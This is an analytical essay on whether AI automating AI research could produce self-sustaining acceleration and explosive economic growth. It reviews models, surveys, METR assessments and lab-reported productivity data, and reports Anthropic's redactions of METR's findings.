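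The data cannot settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same level in every company and year, and they acknowledge that it could make their estimate for such experiments badly wrong. The main estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of computing power. A different calculation lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

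The outcome may depend on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a run at one thousandth of full scale gives a reliable answer, a laboratory can do a thousand times as many tests. That would speed up research, but Whitfill and Wu show that a constant advantage doesn't change the condition for acceleration. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

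Even with unlimited chips, there would be limits to how much adding researchers helps. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls it implausible that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, because research can be divided into only so many useful parallel tasks. It still predicts that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects more friction and repetition as laboratories put more agents on a problem. In the idea production function, both arguments correspond to a λ that falls as research effort rises.

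### Improvements that need larger training runs

Computing power also affects how much a software improvement helps. An earlier study estimated that training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements produced this gain. They trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more computing power the models needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

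They then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with scale. The advantage was about 8-fold at the lower of two performance levels and 29-fold at the higher. Extrapolated to the computing power of a typical notable model in 2023, it was 352-fold. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and all other changes gave about 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the total comes from the first two changes, whose effects depend on the size of the training run. For a very small run of 10^16 calculations, the total gain was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

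Efficiency can appear to improve steadily even when new ideas don't arrive steadily. As companies trained larger models every year, the Transformer saved them more computing power every year. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that all use the same recent design. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a standard Transformer.

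A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would get the whole benefit of an advance like the Transformer at once and would then have to find another. Such advances have been rare, and they may be hard to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement that matters greatly at large scale can look modest or even harmful in a small test. This makes it less likely that AI researchers could get around a shortage of chips by running small experiments.

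Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that software progress might be half as fast if computing power for training stopped growing. This would halve r and could "very plausibly" prevent an acceleration. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for r already includes a deduction of nearly this size, from 3 to 1.7, for having no new scales of hardware to explore, so halving the estimate would count much of the same problem twice. But the deduction could still be too small. Tadepalli's average for efficiency growth includes a rate of 0.09 a year based only on improvements that don't depend on scale. Using this rate instead of the average would put the returns on efficiency at about 0.1.

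That figure is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes nobody will make another discovery like the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so a small error in the measured slope would change the 352-fold figure considerably. Their study ends in 2023, before reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning, which have produced much of the progress since.

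### Data

Some of what researchers count as better algorithms may be better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han describe an experiment that separates the two. They trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

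Most of the collections were selections from the same archive of web pages. Patel and Han describe better filtering as using up a finite stock, because there is a limit to how well developers can filter the same pages. If much of past software progress came from better filtering, estimates of r based on that progress would be too high for a laboratory that had already found the best pages.

But the experiment is small, and small models probably gain more from careful selection than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. It also left out synthetic data, which AI models generate. And filtering may be easy to automate, since an AI system can train many small models on different selections and keep the selection that works best. A laboratory might then quickly use up the remaining gains from filtering.

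Forethought distinguishes between the quantity of data, its quality and the range of skills it covers. Quantity is the least worrying for a software loop, because part of software progress is learning as much from less data. Quality is a bigger problem. Companies can now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work, but once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is possible, for instance if AI thinks longer about each example or practises on problems whose answers it can check.

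Today's models know the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written anything about it yet. Models that need many examples to learn a new concept could then become worse at AI research just after a breakthrough, until the laboratory training them has produced enough material about the new design.

Forethought argues that both problems would slow progress without preventing acceleration, because they would make each step harder by about the same proportion. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, later steps can still be shorter than earlier ones. In the idea production function, v falls and β stays the same. The conclusion depends on the added difficulty staying constant. If producing useful data becomes harder with each generation of models, β rises, and a large enough rise would stop the acceleration.

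### When the easy gains run out

Research could still accelerate for a while despite these limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that a loop can be strong enough to accelerate at first and then weaken when it reaches a bottleneck.

Suppose that r is 1.2, θ is 0.5 and there are ten research tasks AI can do for every one that only people can do. If that ratio stays fixed, growth speeds up only while η × r is above one, so η must be above 0.83. This holds when AI labour is between 5 and 20 times human labour. Below 5, people still supply a substantial part of research effort, because some of them work alongside AI on tasks it can do. Above 20, the tasks that only people can do limit progress. Software becomes four times as efficient while growth speeds up. Progress then slows unless AI learns to do more of the tasks.

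Discoveries could run out in a similar way. Tadepalli describes a model by Cunningham and Shetty in which research is like picking apples and AI can reach only up to a certain height. Plentiful AI labour would quickly pick all the apples within reach, and progress would then depend on how fast AI's reach improved. AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, which a company can do only once. A company whose progress doubled after it automated some of its research could therefore be seeing the start of a lasting acceleration or a short burst.

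Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects AI to keep improving extremely fast but argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He bases this on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That paper's own rough calculation found a much smaller gap, with a gain of 9 per cent per index point when 15 per cent is needed. If Naam's factor refers to the same threshold, the gain per point would be only 1.5 to 3 per cent.

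That would mean AI makes research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over two years, instead of the fourfold gain on which the 9 per cent figure is based. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be wrong too. The loop's strength can also change, because each task AI learns to do makes a laboratory's existing AI labour more valuable.

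## How much AI has raised research productivity so far

Whether the loop can sustain itself depends partly on how much AI already adds to research. Most published figures cover an early stage of the work, such as how quickly a programmer finishes a task or how much code a company produces. A gain at that stage speeds up AI progress only if it raises total research effort and the extra effort leads to better models, and some of the gain usually disappears at each step.

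### From faster coding to faster progress

If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes coding four times as fast, ten hours of work takes 6.25 hours, so each researcher gets 1.6 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, they would get only twice as much done. If labour and computing power for experiments have equal weight, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, the 1.6-fold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of 1.6^0.5, or about 1.26. Since only about half of recent AI progress came from software, total progress becomes about 13 per cent faster.

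| Stage | Only coding is four times as fast | All of researchers' work is four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Work done per researcher | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| Research effort | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| Total AI progress | 1.13 times | 1.5 times |

These figures assume that AI makes researchers faster. If it works more like adding researchers, duplication reduces the gains further.

Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress. The company's research staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough.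 By the method in the table, the required gain is 9-fold if labour has a weight of one half, and 27-fold if it has a weight of one third, the value Ho and Whitfill use. The disagreement may therefore be more about how far research depends on computing power than about how useful AI is to programmers.

### Trials and surveys

The best-known randomized trial found that AI slowed programmers down. METR ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning the tasks on which they could use AI. ej88's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data* reports a 20 per cent slowdown. The tools of that period did far less work on their own than current agents do, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

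METR began a second trial later in 2025, in which AI made developers about 6 per cent faster on average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reports speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent, depending on the context. By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without it, and one finished none of those tasks (METR, 2026). If developers avoided the tasks on which AI would have helped most, the trial missed the largest gains. Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was running. METR calls its central estimate "likely a bad proxy for the real productivity impact". It thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but has only weak evidence about how much.

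Surveys can estimate how much AI raises productivity without requiring anyone to stop using it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

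Speed and value differ because people choose different tasks once they have AI. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data dashboard in an hour, when building it by hand would have taken a week. That is a fortyfold gain in speed, but the researcher would never have spent a week on the dashboard, because it adds little to the project. Value is therefore a closer measure of research effort than speed is, though people find it harder to judge.

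METR had good reason to be wary of the answers. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had cut their working time by about 20 per cent when it had increased it by about 20 per cent, an error of about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who know that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may also be unusually keen on AI.

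The same people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. On these figures, the value of their work rose by about 54 per cent in the first year and would rise by another 25 per cent in the second. They expected AI to keep helping more but did not expect the gains to speed up. However, few of them could see what was happening inside the leading AI companies, where people had earlier access to better models.

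### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's numbers are higher. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was merging. They say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

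The fourfold estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Respondents compared their output using Mythos Preview, an advanced Claude model, with what they would have produced without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude cases like the dashboard. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still include such work. Favaro and Clark also think the true gain was somewhat lower, but find a severalfold speed-up plausible for many of the staff.

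Some of the extra work is useful even if nobody would have done it by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic benefited from the fixes, but it did not gain four years of research, because it would never have assigned an engineer to the job for that long.

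The poll also improved on two earlier Anthropic surveys, which had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's survey of AI use provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday by mid-August 2026. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than the total human working time. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. But running time measures the effort put into research rather than the results, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to the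 total as one that spends a day finding a serious bug.

Researchers at OpenAI also ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Its computing power had grown a lot over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

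In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. Since no share can exceed 100 per cent, this one must have started at 1 per cent or less. It could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would mean very different things for research effort.

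A measure of how much work AI completes by itself would be more informative. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite one from a September 2026 report by Favaro and Peter Wright of Anthropic. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If people had moved their time to the other 74 per cent, they would have got about 1.35 times as much done (1/0.74). The factor would be 2 at 50 per cent and 10 at 90 per cent, so later steps in automation raise output far more than early ones. This calculation leaves out AI's help with work that people still direct closely, which is probably the source of much of the present gain.

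### Doing research and choosing it

AI is best at research when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so they don't measure gains in real training, but the comparison with people is fair.

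Anthropic has also had agents work on a more open problem, how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week. A team of agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

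To test judgement, Anthropic looked at 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

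Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so a score of 64 per cent does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its users. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. A laboratory that always followed the model's advice would therefore lose many good decisions. To benefit, it would need the judgement to recognise when its researchers were about to make a poor choice.

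OpenAI's records show a similar division of labour. Its researchers use agents for more kinds of work than they did in January 2026, but very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. Even on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful attempts.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge this gap but doubt it will slow progress much. They argue that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that. If people do only the small part of the work that sets the direction, each can oversee far more research than before. Anthropic's experience partly supports this but also reveals bottlenecks. Its staff now produce more ideas than the company can pursue, and they write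 code faster than colleagues can review it. AI can also help with review, as Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Mathematics is an extreme case of work that is easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof without running an experiment or asking an expert, so AI can try a problem thousands of times and learn from every attempt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* groups mathematics with games and software development as fields where progress could be much faster than in messier subjects. Some AI research is also easy to check, such as making a training program faster without changing its results. But a laboratory may learn whether a new model design works at full scale only after an expensive training run. Success on famous mathematical problems is therefore better evidence that AI can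 answer precisely posed questions than that it can decide which experiments deserve the computing power.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

The trials, surveys and code counts do not measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure this. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

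Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

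METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In that case, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.18 times its old level without AI, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If half of progress still comes from software, software research must have become a little more than twice as fast. In the earlier table, a fourfold gain in all of researchers' work produces almost the same speed-up. This makes the staff's estimate seem more plausible, but the agreement is weak evidence because neither number is precise. The result also fits poorly with Anthropic's calculation that doubling the pace would take a gain ten times larger than its staff reported.

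Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes another of METR's conclusions, that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

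Anthropic had been less definite in private than in public. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public report in August 2026 said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

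This pace would have surprised many forecasters a year earlier, although it is still short of the tripling they were asked about. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert put the chance that growth in effective computing power (software efficiency multiplied by computing power) would triple by 2029 at 20 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 8 per cent.

Benchmarks may also become a worse guide as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic could make its models twice as good at tasks with clear instructions without improving them as much at choosing research directions.

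### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

A doubled pace does not by itself put Anthropic above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, sets at 15 per cent more research productivity per point on Epoch AI's index. The threshold comes from following an improvement once around the loop, from software efficiency to more capable models, then to more research effort and back to efficiency:

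r × m × s > 1

Here r is the returns to research, m is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and s is the number of points that models gain when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Cunningham and colleagues set s at 6.5 because models trained with 2.7 times as much computing power have scored about 6.5 points higher, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r at one because software efficiency and research effort had both grown about threefold a year. The condition becomes m > 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. At exactly that value, gaining 4.5 points doubles research effort, and efficiency then doubles again as quickly as before.

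Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point, based on two Claude models 16 points apart. The older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. To get the estimate, they spread the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll evenly over the 16 points. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so m is 1.39 ÷ 16, or about 0.09.

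| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Rise per point (m) | r × m × s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| About 12 times | 15% | 1 |

For the loop to sustain itself over this period, better models would have had to make research about 12 times as productive. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, better models would have to multiply research effort more than eightfold every year to keep the loop at the threshold.

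The estimate of m from the poll is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Even if the staff were right, research effort would only have doubled, assuming labour has a weight of one half. That makes m about 4 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues also outline a way to calculate m without relying on self-reported productivity. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input shows roughly how much that input matters. For example, if a tenth of research spending goes on running AI researchers, 1 per cent more of them adds about 0.1 per cent to research effort. Older estimates suggest that one point on the index is equivalent to having about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers, so m would be between 1.5 and 3 per cent at that spending share. Even if a point is equivalent to 30 per cent more AI researchers, a company would have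 to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. No laboratory publishes this share.

The threshold of 15 per cent is uncertain too. The paper lists estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort grew threefold a year in every case, they lead to very different thresholds:

| Growth in efficiency per year | What it covers | r | Threshold for m |
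|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training at the largest scale | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Value used in the test | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | All improvements to software | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest of these estimates, 9 per cent would be enough, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. The growth of research effort is no better known. The assumed threefold rise gives almost no weight to AI labour, but OpenAI's announcement suggests that companies now use far more of it. If total effort has been growing faster than threefold, r is lower and the threshold is higher. The value of 6.5 rests on the assumption that a gain in efficiency is equivalent to more computing power, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important software improvements pay off mainly in larger training runs.

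Most of these problems make 9 per cent look too high for the period as a whole. But it is also an average, and the latest models may be adding more per point than earlier ones did. If research productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, m would have been 6 per cent at first and 17 per cent at the end, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe m has been rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which were too weak to be useful in a laboratory. The rapid growth in work that AI completes without close supervision also suggests that m has been rising. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold but is probably getting closer with newer systems.

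### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues mainly ask companies for three kinds of data: how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. The first two would narrow the estimate of r, and the second would also help estimate m. Companies already have much of this information in their accounts and training records.

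Ho and Whitfill propose trials that assign computing budgets at random. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour in such trials as well, because that is cheaper than varying the number of people. It is cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expect little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, research needs the two together.

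METR also recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, about productivity instead of asking the people using the tools. It suggests asking about the value of the work rather than its speed, and surveying the same people again to see whether their predictions come true. A trial that compared researchers using this year's model with researchers using last year's would come closer to measuring m than any trial so far, and nobody would have to work without AI.

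Companies have commercial reasons to keep such data private, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment show. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, therefore want policymakers to consider making companies report a standard set of measures to governments and independent auditors, who could then see whether the loop was getting stronger without competitors having to see the figures.

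## Whether faster research raises economic output

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate concerns the technological loop. The economic loop also requires those models to raise output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this link as an elasticity, the percentage rise in output that follows from a 1 per cent rise in AI capability. With an elasticity of 0.5, making AI 10 per cent more capable raises output by about 5 per cent.

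The strength of the economic loop is proportional to this elasticity. Suppose 1 per cent more output eventually pays for enough chips and data to make AI 0.4 per cent more capable. If the elasticity is 1, a 1 per cent improvement in AI leads to a further 0.4 per cent improvement after one pass through the loop. If the elasticity is 0.1, the further improvement is only 0.04 per cent. If it is zero, only the technological loop remains.

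Output can mean either GDP or one company's revenue. An AI company with growing revenue can buy more chips even if GDP hardly grows, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. But AI companies' revenue can grow faster than the economy only until those companies make up a large part of it.

### When AI improves mainly at improving AI

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into software research, so AI could improve faster and faster at designing AI without economic growth speeding up.

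They think this could happen if larger training runs make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, but a shortage of data holds it back in other practical work. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency raises efficiency's growth rate by 15 per cent but makes further efficiency gains 19 per cent less useful outside the laboratory. After ten doublings, efficiency would be growing about four times as fast as at the start, but broad capability only about half as fast.

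Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and might later spread to harder tasks. The elasticity would then be small but not zero. If easily checked work accounted for 5 per cent of all costs and AI did it at no cost, the freed resources could raise output by about 5 per cent, but further improvement at the same tasks would add very little.

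### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but doubt that GDP will follow. They consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that their uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

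They recommend thinking about how much wealth people will have before thinking about growth rates. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year would double output in 15 years, which they already regard as massive. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would multiply output by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30.

Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows such rates. If machines can replace workers, a shortage of labour no longer holds growth back, and even a textbook model can produce a short-term explosion. They argue that such predictions depend on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

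- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and development, which makes technology grow explosively.

The assumption about spending matters because GDP growth is roughly an average of growth in each part of the economy, weighted by spending. Suppose automated goods take 30 per cent of spending, and their price falls tenfold relative to everything else. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of goods is 0.5, the share of spending on automated goods falls to about 12 per cent. Rapid growth in their production then adds much less to GDP growth. People might spend more of their money on land, or on services they want a person to provide.

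Their argument connects most directly to the self-reinforcing loop through its assumption about research. With a capital share of 0.4, output growth of 10 per cent a year requires technology growth of about 6 per cent, once the stock of machines has caught up. If β is 3.1 and λ is 1, raising technology growth from 1.3 to 6 per cent immediately requires 4.6 times as much research effort. Keeping it there for ten years requires about 30 times the original effort by the end, because ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and r is unchanged, the effort required by the end is about 140 times the original.

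These numbers are large but do not make the assumption absurd. At the pace Trammell and Korinek report, chips could run thirty times as many virtual researchers in about four years, given good enough software. But the β of 3.1 describes research across the whole economy, much of which needs laboratories, prototypes and trials. These would also have to increase thirtyfold, unless better thinking could replace them. An acceleration confined to AI software would therefore not be enough.

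Moll has also bet on his view, staking $240,000 with Andrew Ho against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, who bet on fast growth. Under the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if real American GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak, counting only peaks at least a year old. A rebound from a recession would not count.

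At these odds, the fast-growth side comes out ahead on average if its chance of winning is above 20 per cent. Taking the other side therefore only requires believing that this chance is below 20 per cent, which is a weaker claim than "extremely unlikely". The bet also uses a higher growth threshold than the essay, so growth of 12 per cent a year would contradict Moll and Imas's argument, but Moll would still win the bet.

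### The argument for growth above 30 per cent

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review arguments for and against "explosive growth", which they define as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. This definition doesn't require growth to reach infinity in finite time. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will occur by the end of this century, but warn against much confidence in that estimate.

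One of their arguments concerns an economy in which machines can do all the work. Output is then A · K^b, where K is the stock of machines and b measures how much extra output more machines produce. If nothing else is scarce, b is 1, because twice as many machines can make twice as much. If land or other fixed resources hold production back, b is lower. Growth accelerates if:

r + b > 1

If r is 0.32, b only has to exceed 0.68. As in Davidson and colleagues' condition, growth can accelerate despite low returns to research because extra output can be invested in machines for making goods as well as for research.

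Erdil and Besiroglu's other main argument needs no technological progress at all. In their model, AI workers can do everything people do, and the economy builds more of them by investing part of its output. Output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of enough computing power to match a human brain. At that cost, investing 20 per cent of output is enough, which is within the range of Western countries' past saving rates. If this argument is right, Moll and Imas's assumption about explosive technology growth is not strictly necessary, because cheap enough AI workers could produce double-digit growth even if technology stayed fixed.

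The required saving rate would be higher if AI workers cost more or lost value faster than the calculation allows for. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper, acknowledges that the cost of robots is unclear and that demand could drive up the price of chips. If each AI worker cost three times as much, the economy would have to invest about 43 per cent of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that machines lose far less than 30 per cent of their value a year. If AI workers and other machines lost 20 per cent a year, the required saving rate would rise from 20 to 33 per cent even at the original cost.

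They also argue that rapid automation could cause a brief surge in growth, even if automation then stopped. If automation multiplies output by ten, output grows by 26 per cent a year if the change takes ten years, but by only 6 per cent a year if it takes 40.

Very fast growth may not require full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from Epoch AI, reports simulations using the default settings of Epoch's GATE model of AI and the economy. In these, growth exceeds 20 per cent a year once AI does about 30 per cent of economically useful tasks, and reaches 30 per cent once AI does 50 to 70 per cent of them. *The limits to explosive growth*, by a critic at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes Davidson's 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review as useful thought experiments but limited in their methods. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that such predictions apply growth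 models outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic Institute, 2026) describes three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030 but gives no probabilities for them.

| Scenario | What AI does by 2030 | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Yearly GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
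| Modest | Has an effect similar to the internet's | 1.6% higher | Less than half a point above the usual 2% |
| Substantial | Could do half of knowledge work, but firms use it for much less | 8.3% higher | About 4% |
| Extreme | Does almost half of today's knowledge work | 32.4% higher | 15% |

The substantial scenario's growth rate is close to Moll and Imas's baseline. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15 per cent, or about 14.6 per cent per person if the population grows at the same slow rate as the model's workforce. That is almost enough to settle the public bet.

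Korinek and colleagues calculate the direct effect of AI on TFP approximately by multiplying four numbers. In the substantial scenario, labour receives 60 per cent of income, AI affects 30 per cent of the tasks people do, firms use it 40 per cent of the time on those tasks, and it cuts costs by 0.45 in logarithmic terms, or about 36 per cent:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

TFP therefore rises by about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more because automation also leads firms to invest in more machines. In this formula, adoption matters as much as capability. If AI could do twice as many tasks but firms used it half as often, the TFP gain would be the same. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 forecasts, by Daron Acemoglu and by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that reach very different results from the same equation.

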